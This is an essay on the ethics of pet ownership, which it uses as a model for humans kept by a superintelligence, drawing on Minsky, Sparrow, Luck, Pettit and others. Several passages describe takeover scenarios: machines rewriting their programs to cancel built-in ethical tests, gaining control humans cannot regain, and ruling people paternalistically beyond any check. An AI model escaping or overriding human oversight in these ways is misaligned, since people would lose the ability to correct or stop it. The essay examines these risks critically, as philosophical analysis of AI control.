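# Pets as a model of care combined with total control, and the idea of humans kept as pets by AI

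## How pets are kept, and how the idea of humans as pets arose

A pet, or companion animal, is an animal that people keep mainly for company or pleasure. Owners feed and house their pets, pay for their medical care and often grieve for them. They also decide where the animals live, whether they breed and, often, when they die. Since at least 1970, people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) have used this relationship to imagine how humans might live under a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human thinking in almost every field. They imagine a kept human, a person well cared for by an AI that has final control over his or her life. Like a pet's owner, the AI is a keeper, one that looks after another being and controls its life.

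### The practice of keeping pets

Dogs are the most common pets in the world, followed by cats. The review article *Companions, Captives, Kin* (2024) puts the number of dogs in the United Kingdom at 12.5 million, in a third of households, and estimates that 62% of British households have a pet. The share of households with a dog is 43% in Poland and 66% in Argentina. Europeans keep about 93 million dogs. The review puts the number of pet cats worldwide at 370 million and the number of free-roaming cats at 480 million. Researchers have studied fish less, though people in the United States alone keep an estimated 151 million ornamental fish.

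In 2018 Europeans spent 21 billion euros on pet food and 18.5 billion on other pet products and services. Businesses sell owners many services, including veterinary care, grooming, training, transport and pet sitting. Most owners expect no income from their animals, so the spending is a fair sign of attachment.

In law, though, a pet is property, and "owner" is the accurate word. Owners often also have a duty of care, which the review describes as minimal. British law lets people keep almost any animal that is not on a banned list. A 2021 survey of licences found about 4,000 dangerous animals in private hands in Great Britain, including lions, tigers, crocodilians and elephants. Officials base these licences on the risk to the public, and the rules are meant mainly to prevent escapes. Pets do have some protections that farm animals lack. In 2018, for example, the United States closed a legal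 gap that had let people eat pet dogs and cats.

Such protection can also disappear, and even a devoted owner cannot always shield a dog from the state. Under Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, the authorities must destroy a dog of a banned type unless it is on an index of exempted dogs and its owner follows strict conditions, such as muzzling it in public. Assessors go by the dog's appearance, not its behaviour. In 2024 the government added the XL bully, a large crossbreed, to the list, and people who had lawfully owned one then needed a certificate to keep it.

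Within these limits, an owner has six main powers over a pet:

- Movement. The owner decides where the animal lives and when it may leave the house, yard or cage. With dogs, the owner usually also sets the times for walking, eating and toileting.
- Company. The owner decides which people and animals the pet meets, and whether it lives with any of its own kind. Caged rabbits, guinea pigs and birds often do not.
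- Reproduction. The owner can mate the animal, prevent it from mating, or have a vet neuter it, that is, remove its reproductive organs by surgery.
- Bodily form. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and in doing so they choose the size, coat and skull of animals not yet born. Buyers steer those choices by what they pay for.
- Transfer. The owner can sell the animal, give it away or hand it to a shelter. The animal has no say in who keeps it next.
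- Death. The owner can ask a vet to kill the animal, usually to end its suffering but in many places for other reasons too. Shelters kill some of the animals that owners give up.

Humans have controlled breeding more in some pet species than in others. Breeders shaped much of the dog's present form, whereas cats, as *Companions, Captives, Kin* points out, have evolved overwhelmingly by breeding freely.

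Owners also use these powers very differently. The philosopher Gary Varner sorts households by the space they allow the animal: some treat a dog or cat almost as a domestic partner with the run of the house, some restrict it to certain rooms, and some keep it chained in the yard or in a cage. *Companions, Captives, Kin* collects surveys in which one in four owners in Perth never walked the dog, as did more than half in New South Wales. In Tennessee, only 36% of owners went on walks with their dogs. In Britain, the Kennel Club found that one in five owners did not walk the dog daily. Many cat owners let their cats roam because they think cats need to.

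A cat that roams still depends on someone to let it out. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as subjection to a power that can interfere in a person's choices without being answerable to that person, even if it never interferes. A generous owner and a neglectful one have much the same powers over an animal, though they give it different lives.

### Minsky, Shannon and Wozniak

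The idea that a person could be a pet is older than computers. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued that people make pets by combining dominance with affection, and that they have done this to other people (children, women, slaves, entertainers) as well as to animals, plants and even fountains. His examples range from imperial Rome to imperial Russia. Tuan saw kindness and control as parts of one practice, which for him explained why people are cruel to the same creatures they dote on. *Companions, Captives, Kin* accepts his point about domination but objects that he groups very different relationships together, when an animal's species and people's regard for it affect what its life is like.

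Writers on AI have imagined machines keeping humans as pets. The best-known version comes from Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the founders of AI research. Darrach (1970) reported conversations with him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine feature about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, and one of incalculable power not long after. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more likely. Both periods passed without such a machine.

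The remark about pets comes near the end of an argument about dependence. Darrach wrote that people would hand more and more decisions to computers, including medical diagnosis, economic planning and military strategy. After a time nobody could simply pull the plug. Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply. Programmers could build in a test of every important decision for its value to human beings, but a machine able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test, even without malice. Such a machine could also design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Minsky feared that this process might get out of control. If a computer in charge of the economy or of nuclear defences came to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, it could destroy the social order, or humanity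 itself. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added the now famous line, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

In context, the remark is a warning. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems that a society needs to survive. If that effort failed, people might be left to live as pets, and even that would depend on luck, because they would have lost the means to secure it for themselves. *Life* also printed the line in large type at the top of the page, without the argument that led up to it.

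The exact wording may not be reliable, because it comes from Darrach's article, which is excitable, credits the robot with an ego and gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky also had a reputation for saying things for effect. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit this habit. The associate asked him to check whether Minsky meant a remark, and to leave it out unless Minsky said it three times. The line about pets may therefore have been partly a joke, but the worry behind it seems serious, since Minsky also told Darrach that he had warned the Pentagon officials who paid for much of the research "again and again" that they were getting into dangerous country.

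In the same article, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, feared that if machines took over routine work too quickly, masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". This fear is closer to the life of a pampered pet, because it concerns what comfort might do to people, whoever is in control.

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made a similar comparison in an interview with the magazine *Omni*. He said he could visualize a time "when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, the conversation had turned to the limits of digital computers and to artificial neural networks, and Shannon was suggesting that machines would one day far surpass human intelligence. That reading fits his words, but the article is inconsistent about how humans would fare. Its headline presents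 the remark as a warning, while its text interprets it in terms of companionship, mutual love and loyalty.

Shannon's sentence on its own supports neither reading. The phrase "what dogs are to humans" applies to a dog asleep on its owner's bed, but also to a dog that the police have seized because it is a banned type. It also applies to the dogs that people across Asia kill for meat, which number 30 million a year according to *Companions, Captives, Kin* and include some abandoned pets. The remark is most safely read as a claim about relative ability that leaves open how humans would be treated.

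Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak saw the comparison as hopeful. He said that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time" (2015 report, quoted in Luck, 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). He seems to have taken the comparison to show that the weaker party can have a comfortable life. He chose a favourable example, since the family pet has the run of the house. Here he mentions the care but not the control, and he gives no reason why a machine would provide that care, which Minsky had attributed to luck.

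### Three uses of the comparison

Minsky, Shannon and Wozniak made different kinds of statements when they compared humans to pets. A writer can use the comparison to predict what a stronger agent would do, to judge whether the resulting life would be acceptable, or to make an imbalance of power vivid. These uses need different evidence, and arguments about kept humans fail when a writer defends one use with evidence suited to another.

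Used as a forecast, the comparison means that a far stronger agent would treat humans roughly as humans treat their pets. Anyone who makes this forecast must explain why the agent would want humans around at all. People keep dogs largely for company, and some scholars link the recent growth of pet keeping to the insecurity of modern life. A machine may have no such need. Humans also treat the same species differently in different places. Ferrets and rats are common pets in many countries, but authorities in New Zealand class them as invasive pests and endorse trapping and poisoning them. A forecaster must therefore also explain why the agent would treat humans as pets rather than pests. Minsky did not try to explain this, and said only that machines "might" keep people and that people would be lucky if they did.

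People who use the pet comparison to judge a possible future assume kind treatment and ask whether a person should want the life that comes with it. Luck does this for a friendly AI, which is generally well disposed to humans but may have some goals that differ from theirs. He compares building one to boarding a plane. Passengers accept a small risk of a fatal crash because the best outcome, and the normal one, is a safe arrival. Suppose instead that the best outcome were a hijacking that ended, after a few traumatic days, with everyone released unharmed. Passengers would refuse to board without needing to know the odds. If life as a pet is like the safe arrival, people still have to ask how likely it is. If it is like the hijacking, they can reject it without asking, provided, as Luck adds, that the alternatives are no worse. He contrasts Wozniak, who is hopeful, with the philosopher Robert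 Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would take away much of people's freedom. To assess this dispute, we need to know what the best-kept pets have, what they lack, and whether a human would miss it more than a dog does.

When the comparison is used only as a picture, it has to be right only about power, which is much less than its other two uses require. Most people have had control over a pet, so imagining themselves in the pet's place makes the difference in power easy to grasp. The picture can still mislead, because "pet" is an affectionate word and a reader may take the affection to be part of the speaker's claim, as TechRadar did with Shannon. It also leaves out a difference that matters to both of the other uses. Humans, unlike pets, would have built their keeper, or at least its ancestors, and might have had some influence over what sort of keeper it became.

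If a survey found that nearly every owner keeps a pet for life, that would be good news about human owners but weak support for a forecast about AI, whose attachments, if it had any, need not resemble theirs. It would also leave largely open whether the arrangement is acceptable, since an owner who never gives the animal up still holds all six powers over it. Evidence that breeders have given some dogs bodies that make them suffer is of almost no use in predicting whether an AI would breed humans, but it bears directly on how far one should trust affection to restrain a keeper who has that power.

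## Whether keeping pets can be just

An owner's love for a pet does not settle whether the owner may hold so much power over it. In eighteenth-century Britain, many critics of pet keeping objected instead that owners were too kind to their animals and wasted on lapdogs what they owed to other people, as Tague explains in *Animal Companions* (2015). By 1800, many Britons saw the love of pets as a sign of virtue. Tague also describes a modern headstone in Hartsdale, New York, on which the "Mommy" and "Daddy" of three dogs mourn them as "my most precious possessions". Recent writers on the ethics of pets disagree about whether anyone can justly both love and possess an animal.

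### Tuan on dominance and affection

The sceptics drew on Tuan's account of pets as the product of dominance and affection. In *Dominance and Affection* (1984), he wrote that dominance without affection produces only a victim. *Companions, Captives, Kin* quotes him as saying that affection makes domination "softer, more acceptable" and is possible only between unequals. People use a pet for pleasure, adornment or prestige, not for practical work. Tuan calls it "a diminished being" that its owner can play with or set aside at will.

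Sometimes the diminishment is physical. Breeders have turned the goldfish, a kind of carp, into a household ornament, and some varieties have bulging eyes or doubled tails that make it hard to see or swim. Tuan's other cases include the Pekinese, which breeders gave a permanently juvenile look. Kirkus Reviews (1984) lists dwarfs, castrati, court fools and harem girls among his human examples. The castrati are closest to the goldfish, since someone altered a boy's body to please an audience.

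The Kirkus reviewer admired Tuan's learning but thought he argued "doubtless too reductively" that practically all uses of power are egocentric. The objection is serious. A parent who straps a child into a car seat and a parent who dresses the child up as a doll both use power, but only the second does so for his or her own pleasure. If Tuan condemns both, he has no way to distinguish wrong uses of power from acceptable ones. If he condemns only the second, his criticism may not apply to owners who restrain a dog for the dog's sake. He is still right on the more limited point that an owner's affection is no evidence that the owner does not dominate the animal.

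### The case for ending pet-breeding

Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, who teach law at Rutgers University, believe that people should care for the pets that already exist and stop breeding new ones. Francione set out the reasoning in *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans* (2007), an essay on his website, Abolitionist Approach. He starts from the fact that pets are legally property. The law protects an owner's choice to treat a dog as one of the family, just as it protects a car owner's choice to change the oil every thousand miles. It also protects an owner who keeps a guard dog chained in the yard with minimal food and shelter and no company. How the animal lives depends on how much its owner values it. Some campaigners want owners to call themselves "guardians", but Francione thinks the new name is meaningless because the legal powers stay the same. He compares pet ownership to human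 slavery, which had to end however kindly some masters behaved.

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Ownership and justice for animals* (2009) that owning animals is not necessarily unjust, because ownership does not give absolute control over the thing owned. Owners have different rights in different contexts, so people could own animals while the law gave those animals meaningful rights and counted their interests equally. British law has moved a little way in this direction. Under the Animal Welfare Act, which came into effect in England and Wales in 2007, keepers must provide suitable housing and adequate food, protect the animal from pain and let it behave normally, as Cochrane notes in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009). Anyone there who treated a dog like the guard dog in Francione's example would very probably break the law. The property argument is therefore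 a good reason to change the law but does less to justify ending pet keeping.

Francione's deeper objection is to pets' dependence on people, which such reforms would not end. He would end the breeding of pets even if the law no longer treated them as property, required owners to treat a dog much as they would a child, and allowed killing one only in circumstances where some people would accept assisted suicide for a human. A dog depends on people for nearly everything, as a small child does, but unlike most children it never grows out of it. People have also bred animals to be compliant, or to have features that please humans and harm the animal. However well they are treated, domesticated animals remain in what he calls "a netherworld of vulnerability", outside nature and not fully part of human society.

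Francione supposes that only two dogs are left in the universe and that all their puppies would find loving homes. Even then, he and his partner would not let them breed. The couple had five rescued dogs at the time, whom he called "refugees of sorts". By 2016, when Francione and Charlton repeated the argument in the magazine *Aeon*, they had six, according to Newser's *It's Time to End Pet Ownership* (2016). Francione also denies that animals have a right to reproduce. If they did, he argues, people would have to let all domesticated species, including farm animals, breed indefinitely, which would prolong what he regards as a moral mistake.

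Nobody mistreats an animal in the example of the last two dogs, so Francione's objection has to rest on dependence alone. He says less about why lifelong dependence would be bad for a dog that is content with it. He calls the relationship neither "natural" nor "normal", but setting a dog's broken leg is also unnatural, and it is plainly good for the dog. Dogs may also be less helpless than he suggests. *Companions, Captives, Kin* notes that cats and feral dogs in some countries live very well without human support, and that Jessica Pierce and Marc Bekoff, who write about dogs' lives, think dogs would probably thrive if humans vanished. If they are right, a pet dog's dependence comes partly from its owner's daily control over what it can do for itself, as well as from breeding.

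### Cochrane on liberty

Cochrane begins his main defence of keeping animals by asking why liberty matters to anyone. In *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, he says that a being has an interest in something if it makes life go better for that being. An interest in liberty is instrumental if liberty helps only by bringing other goods, such as pleasure, and intrinsic if liberty is good for the being in itself. He uses "liberty" broadly to include freedom from interference, control of one's own life and freedom from domination as Pettit defines it.

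Cochrane concludes from two examples that most humans have an intrinsic interest in freedom. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with friends and a loving wife, but does not know that they are actors and that his whole life is a television programme. In the other, a master raises a slave to think her life worth less than his and to want above all to serve him. Truman is happy and the slave gets what she wants, yet most people think both would be better off free. Cochrane explains this by autonomy, the capacity to frame, revise and pursue one's own conception of a good life. Truman and the slave have this capacity, but other people have prevented them from using it.

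He argues that most animals do not have it. Fish, frogs, rats and cats feel, want things and act to get them, and they differ in character, but nothing in their bodies or behaviour suggests that they can reflect on their desires and change them in the light of their values. He compares a dog with a loving owner to a human slave with a kindly master. Both lack liberty, but the dog can still pursue what it wants, such as food, comfort, company and exercise, whereas the slave cannot choose and lead her own life. Similarly, it is obviously harmful to breed and raise a person to be a gymnast, but less obviously harmful to breed and train a horse for show-jumping, provided the horse does not suffer.

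Cochrane thinks it is a mistake to say that an animal lives well only when it lives as its species does in the wild, because this confuses being a good specimen with having a good life. A stag that fights over territory and mates may be a better example of a stag, but losing a fight and being left with a painful, dangerous wound does it no good. The same argument counts against Francione's complaint that life with humans is unnatural for a dog.

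Cochrane concludes that control wrongs most animals only when it harms them, but he does not mean that most present practices are acceptable. An animal's instrumental interest in liberty can be very strong. Polar bears and elephants suffer in small enclosures, and dogs, cats and horses suffer in isolation. He is unsure whether great apes, whales and dolphins are autonomous, so as a precaution he wants states to outlaw keeping them. For other animals he wants stricter regulation instead of abolition.

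Cochrane's argument implies that human infants and people with severe mental disabilities have no intrinsic interest in liberty, since they also lack autonomy in his sense. He accepts this awkward consequence, and says nobody thinks a parent wrongs a baby by putting it in a nappy. He adds that their interests in continued life and in not suffering rule out slavery and painful experiments, but not giving them a part in a play. The reply is consistent, but it concerns what a carer may do to someone who already needs care. Pet keeping also involves bringing new dependants into existence, largely because people enjoy having them, and his most recent critics focus on this.

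### Replies to Cochrane

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt does not dispute Cochrane's main claim but denies that much follows from it. Even if freedom is only a means to other goods for an animal, owners could ignore freedom and supply those goods directly only if they knew what the goods were. In *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* (2015), Schmidt borrows an example of two people who both want to teach. One can choose among ten careers, while the other can only teach or do nothing. The wider choice is still worth having, because people change and often do not know in advance what will suit them. An owner knows even less about a pet, which cannot say what it wants. Pepper and Healey point out in *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership* that even some devoted owners keep a single rabbit in a hutch, unaware that rabbits need the company of other rabbits.

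Schmidt adds that restrictions may distress an animal more than a person, because the animal cannot understand the purpose of a trip to the vet or a journey in a crate. As an example of a better arrangement, he describes Tommy, a dog he knew as a student in Santiago de Chile. A family on Schmidt's street fed Tommy but did not own him. He slept at their house when he chose to, barked at passing cars, visited the neighbours and spent time with other dogs. Schmidt concludes that owners should restrict an animal's freedom only for good reason, such as to prevent suffering. Cochrane could accept much of this, since he never denied that freedom is useful to animals. But Schmidt's view shifts the burden of proof to owners, who would have to justify keeping a cat indoors even if no one had shown that the cat minded.

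Other critics reject Cochrane's premise. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* argues that a being with the capacity for agency has an interest in liberty that a right should protect, even if it lacks autonomy in Cochrane's demanding sense. Healey and Pepper (2025) develop a similar view in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*. They observe that adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar or drink another beer, even though such choices are often unwise and hardly express a plan of life. Following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, they explain this right by the value of controlling one's own experience and surroundings. A dog or a hamster also has its own experiences and acts on its own preferences, so they think such control is part of its well-being too. A hamster loses some of that control when it is kept in a cage shaped like a spaceship, and a dog loses some when its owner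 yanks the lead.

The chocolate bar example is not decisive, because Cochrane could say that the person choosing it is autonomous and that running one's own life includes small decisions. Young children make a better test, since they lack autonomy and yet it seems wrong to push them about for no reason. But Cochrane can attribute that wrong to the child's frustration. Overriding a creature's will usually frustrates it too, so everyday cases rarely show which explanation is correct. The two sides would agree about the yanked lead but disagree about control that the animal never notices.

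Healey and Pepper also object to pet keeping on grounds that do not depend on what the animal feels. They argue that power over others must be justified by the interests of those subject to it. Parents may enjoy bringing up children, but their authority must rest on what the children need. Owners seldom reason this way about pets. When researchers asked British dog owners why they lived with dogs, 51% said that the dogs made them happy, 47% mentioned love and affection, and 35% companionship, according to *Companions, Captives, Kin*. An owner can reply that a pet needs someone to look after it. Healey and Pepper answer with the case of Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she longs to give orders during the rescue. Once the child is in the water, the bystanders must obey her, since only she knows how to organise the rescue. Her power is still illegitimate, because she culpably created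 the need for it. People who breed and buy pets likewise create the need that they use to justify their authority.

No living owner began the domestication of dogs, but Healey and Pepper think people share responsibility for an institution they keep going, as men in the early nineteenth century did for the legal subjection of women. Parenthood is a harder case for them, because parents also create dependants. They reply that parents must raise children to become independent, and that whatever gives people the right to have children does not obviously give them a right to breed other species. Parenthood still shows that creating a dependant is not always wrong, so Healey and Pepper need their further claim that pet keeping is not in the interests of pets as a class.

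They support that claim partly by pointing to risk. The political theorist Robert Goodin holds that dependence is most dangerous when one party has much more power, the other needs what the relationship provides, nobody else supplies it, and the stronger party can withhold it at will. A pet's position closely fits this description, since its owner controls even when it drinks. On this view, dependence is objectionable because people created it when they could have avoided doing so, and because it exposes the animal to misuse and mistakes. This complaint is clearer than Francione's, but reform could partly meet it, for example through inspections or by giving the animal other people to turn to. Healey and Pepper doubt that reform could go far enough, because people want to choose their pets, live with them and have them obey, and none of that is possible without the power that Healey and Pepper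 object to.

### Pets as fellow citizens

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka also start from domesticated animals' dependence on humans but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their *Zoopolis* (2011) proposes making these animals citizens of the societies they live in. All sentient animals would have basic rights, such as the right to life, and citizenship would give domesticated animals the additional rights that come with membership. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, Kymlicka compares this to passengers arriving in a country, who all have human rights, although those rights do not settle who may stay, work or vote there.

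In a later paper quoted in the blog post *Citizenship* (2014), Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals qualify for membership partly because they already live among people and under human government, and partly because humans bred them to depend on human care. *Zoopolis* adds that these animals can communicate, trust and cooperate. Francione concludes from the history of domestication that the relationship should end, while Donaldson and Kymlicka think that history creates a debt to the animals' descendants. They note that the just remedy for American slavery was to make freed people citizens, not to stop them from having children.

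Cochrane's account of autonomy seems to leave animals no active part in shaping their lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply with the idea of dependent agency, which they take from work on citizens with severe intellectual disabilities. On their view, a dependent agent has a say in its life by acting on its own preferences with help from someone who recognises and supports them. A dog shows a preference when it waits at the door, refuses a food or pulls towards one path. Someone who knows the dog well can notice this, offer it alternatives and speak for it when other people make decisions that affect it.

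Under the proposal, people would owe their animals training. A puppy, like a child, would have a right to learn the rules that let it live safely with others, such as not biting, but nobody could train it harshly or mould it merely for human use. Animals could also move freely unless there was a good reason to restrict them. A fence beside a busy road would be justified, but many bans on dogs in parks, shops and trains would not.

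Reproduction is more difficult. Donaldson and Kymlicka object to Francione's plan because it would require people to prevent whole species from breeding. But they would let a community restrict breeding when animals cannot limit their own numbers and the community must look after the offspring, provided that it uses the least intrusive means and takes the animals' interests into account. Medical care would become a right of membership, so treatment would no longer depend on what an owner could afford or chose to spend. Palmer (2013), in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?*, lists among the other benefits a right to political representation and the right not to be killed, which would prevent owners from having healthy pets put down.

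Several critics think that citizenship is the wrong model. Ladwig, in *Animal Rights*, objects that animals have no concept of themselves as free and equal citizens and cannot set out to influence a political community. That is true, but it is also true of babies, whom countries count as citizens. The objection is therefore stronger against making animals voters or lawmakers than against making them members. Cochrane worries about the animals that citizenship leaves out. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) report his view that health care should not be a citizen's right for domesticated animals that happen to belong to a mixed society. A sick wild animal may need treatment just as badly as a domesticated one.

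Donaldson and Kymlicka accuse abolitionists of interfering with animals' reproduction. In the most damaging reply, Healey and Pepper argue that people cannot go on living with companion animals without controlling their reproduction too. More generally, a human helper still decides what the animal's signals mean and whether to act on them. Citizenship would benefit the animal by making helpers answerable to courts and officials, but the judges and officials would also be human.

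### Relaxing control within the home

Nearly twenty years after Tuan, Julie Ann Smith sought a remedy that does not depend on new laws and goes beyond the choice between dominating an animal and setting it free. She proposed that people greatly relax their control over animals at home and put off confident conclusions about what the animals want. She called this a "performance ethic" and modeled it on the House Rabbit Society, an American rescue group that encourages people to keep rabbits loose indoors instead of in hutches. Her caution about interpretation also applies to dependent agency in *Zoopolis*, which works only if the helper reads the animal correctly. A rabbit with the run of a house can show what it prefers in ways that a caged one cannot, but the person still decides whether it may leave the house and whether it breeds.

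In *Companions, Captives, Kin*, Erika Cudworth places homes with pets within a wider system of human domination, which she calls "anthroparchy". The system includes the breeding trade, property law and violence against animals, but she holds that it harms some animals much more than others. In London and Leicestershire, she studied people who lived closely with dogs. Many saw the care as mutual and worried about leaving the dogs alone while they went to work. The study covered only households with a high regard for their animals and took its evidence from the people, so it shows that such relationships are possible but not how common they are. Cudworth concludes that ending all use of animals is "impossible and illusory", and undesirable if some of these relationships are good. She would still reconsider how people breed companion animals, whether the law should treat them as property and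 which species people should keep at all.

### Where the views part

If an owner controlled every part of a dog's life without ever frustrating, hurting or endangering it, Cochrane would have to say that the owner does the dog no wrong, since it has everything that liberty could bring it. Schmidt would doubt that the owner could know this. Healey and Pepper would still object, because people set up the owner's power for human purposes and the dog has no protection if the owner changes. They could agree with Cochrane on every fact about this dog and still disagree about whether control can wrong a being that cannot want self-government.

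The same authors divide differently over dependence. Francione thinks keeping a pet is wrong even in the best home, because the animal remains dependent for life. Healey and Pepper object that people create this dependence needlessly and then control everything the animal needs. Donaldson and Kymlicka regard dependence as an ordinary part of social life, for humans too, and think it unjust only when the dependent party has no say. Cochrane does not object to dependence as such and considers only whether the animal suffers. Evidence that pet dogs are content would therefore matter a lot to his view and hardly at all to Francione's.

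Someone who accepts Cochrane's defence of pet keeping would still have to object to keeping an adult human in the same way, however kind the keeper. Most adults can frame and revise their own aims, and he uses the example of a contented slave to show that control can harm a person who is not unhappy. He allows that adults may choose a life in which others interfere, or hand over some of their decisions, but they must make that choice themselves.

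## Whether humans kept by a kind AI would be free, and how much that would matter

A human kept by a kind superintelligence could be in much the same position as Cochrane's contented slave. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that such a human would be a slave however well the machine behaved. Luck replied the next year that a master of the right kind might not be so bad. Both rely on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, and much of their dispute is about its details.

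### Pettit on domination

On a common view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Isaiah Berlin called this kind of freedom negative liberty. *Digital Domination* (2025) recounts that republican theories of freedom like Pettit's took their present form partly in response to Berlin. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the republican view to ancient Rome. The Romans thought a slave was unfree because she depended on her master's will, however much latitude he gave her.

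Suppose a master is fond of his slave and never gives her an order. She picks her own work, sees whom she likes and comes home when she likes. She does all this by his permission, though on the common view she is free because nobody gets in her way. If he loses his temper, or dies and leaves her to a nephew, she may lose everything overnight and have nobody to appeal to. Pettit's favourite example is a milder one, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing, but she "lives under Torvald's thumb", as Prospect put it in a review of Pettit's *Just Freedom*, because law and custom would let him change his mind.

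In *Republicanism* (1997), which both Sparrow and Luck quote, Pettit set three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so on an "arbitrary" basis, meaning as it pleases, with nothing to make it respect the other's interests or opinions;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

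Pettit's definition of interference goes beyond force to include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. "Arbitrary" means only that nothing checks the power, so even a wise and generous decision can be arbitrary. He is most concerned about domination in what he calls the basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's affairs. The law has to define these liberties so that everyone can exercise them at the same time.

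A slave with a kind master has two separate reasons to worry. The master may turn cruel, which matters less the more reliable his kindness proves. He also has the power to be cruel, however unlikely he is to use it. Pettit calls the first concern probability-based and the second power-based. Sparrow's argument rests mainly on the second, so better evidence of an AI's good character would not answer it.

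Pettit also uses an "eyeball test" for whether people have enough protection from one another. They pass if they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. An employee who laughs at his boss's jokes because the boss could sack him for a sour face does not pass. Sparrow uses the test to find out whether people feel dominated, and assumes that they usually judge their position correctly. Pettit's current wording is stricter, because it requires that people have no good reason for fear, whatever they feel. A timid person may be afraid without good reason, while someone who is brave, or unaware of living under another's power, may feel no fear despite having good reason. Kept humans who had grown up with a gentle machine might talk to it without anxiety, and so seem to pass on Sparrow's reading but fail on Pettit's.

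### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow begins with Minsky's line about pets. He complains that most people who fear superintelligence try to make its motives friendly and overlook its power. He assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive fairly soon, although he says he struggles to form an opinion on whether it will.

Sparrow points out that a pet with the run of the house can run and play only as long as its owner allows it. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, and nothing would force it to take human interests into account. It would therefore meet Pettit's conditions for domination, and humans would be unfree even if it never did anything they disliked. He then considers three defenses of the friendly machine.

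The first defence is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's good. If power is arbitrary when it need not serve the interests of those under it, the power of an AI that always served them might not seem arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power is arbitrary unless something compels the ruler to serve people's interests as they themselves understand them. A king might happen to set the tax that an elected parliament would have chosen, but his subjects could have done nothing if he had set a different one.

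A defender could then suggest that the AI ask people what they want before it acts, so that it only carries out decisions humans have made. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government meets this standard when it justifies its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it.

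A machine that consulted everyone and explained itself patiently would satisfy the first requirement. The second would require humans to have some means of stopping the machine once it no longer persuaded them. Sparrow holds that the ultimate check on any government is the citizens' capacity to overthrow it. The writers he criticises assume that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are right, the machine would consult people only as long as it chose to.

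The last defence is to build the AI so that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow argues that people would still be at the machine's mercy if it could act on such a desire, even if it never had one. He allows that they would remain free if its design made the desire impossible. But he wonders whether a machine with that limit would be a genuine agent, and he doubts that people could impose it on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also be risky, because the machine's built-in idea of human interests might differ from people's own.

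Sparrow may concede too much about this second case. A machine with unchangeable goodwill would still act on its own judgment of what is good for people, who would have no say in it. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls this paternalism and counts it as domination. The machine's designers could perhaps claim to have controlled it by choosing its motives, but their grandchildren could not.

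Sparrow adds that humans under a superintelligence would have good reason to pander to it, much as cats and dogs work to please the people who feed them. Some would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. He concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider doing it at all. He accepts that humans might have to agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he calls the prospect a "threat rather than promise".

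### Whether anything could check such a keeper

Sparrow's standard can look too severe. No single citizen can overthrow a government, and where the army is loyal to the rulers, all the citizens together might fail. Pettit relies on more ordinary safeguards, such as a constitution, independent courts, elections and freedom to protest. He wants these to help citizens deny the state the power to pen them in, single some of them out for worse treatment, or choose laws without regard to their views. If the system works well enough, a man who learns that the state will build a prison near his house has reason to think it was tough luck and not necessarily a sign of ill will.

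These devices work largely because rulers need other people. A president who defies a court needs officials to pass on orders, soldiers to enforce them and taxpayers to fund them, and any of these people may refuse. A superintelligence that ran its own machines would not need them. The everyday checks on governments depend on the possibility of overthrow, and without it a machine could choose whether to obey a court order or accept an election defeat.

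Rost (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He imagines a superintelligence with limited legal authority and judges it by six standards for institutions, including accountability and freedom from domination. On accountability, he mainly compares it to central banks, which are independent but answer to legislators who can assess their results and occasionally change their mandate. A legal right to override a superintelligence would be worth little if people could not use it in practice.

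People dominated by an ordinary institution can restructure it or replace its officials. Rost thinks neither remedy applies if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. He also thinks no existing theory explains what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of an agent so far beyond them. He anticipates the objection that his standards, which come from democratic and republican thought, were bound to produce this verdict. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for real institutions. That is a fair answer, but his verdict still depends on the gap being as wide and permanent as he supposes.

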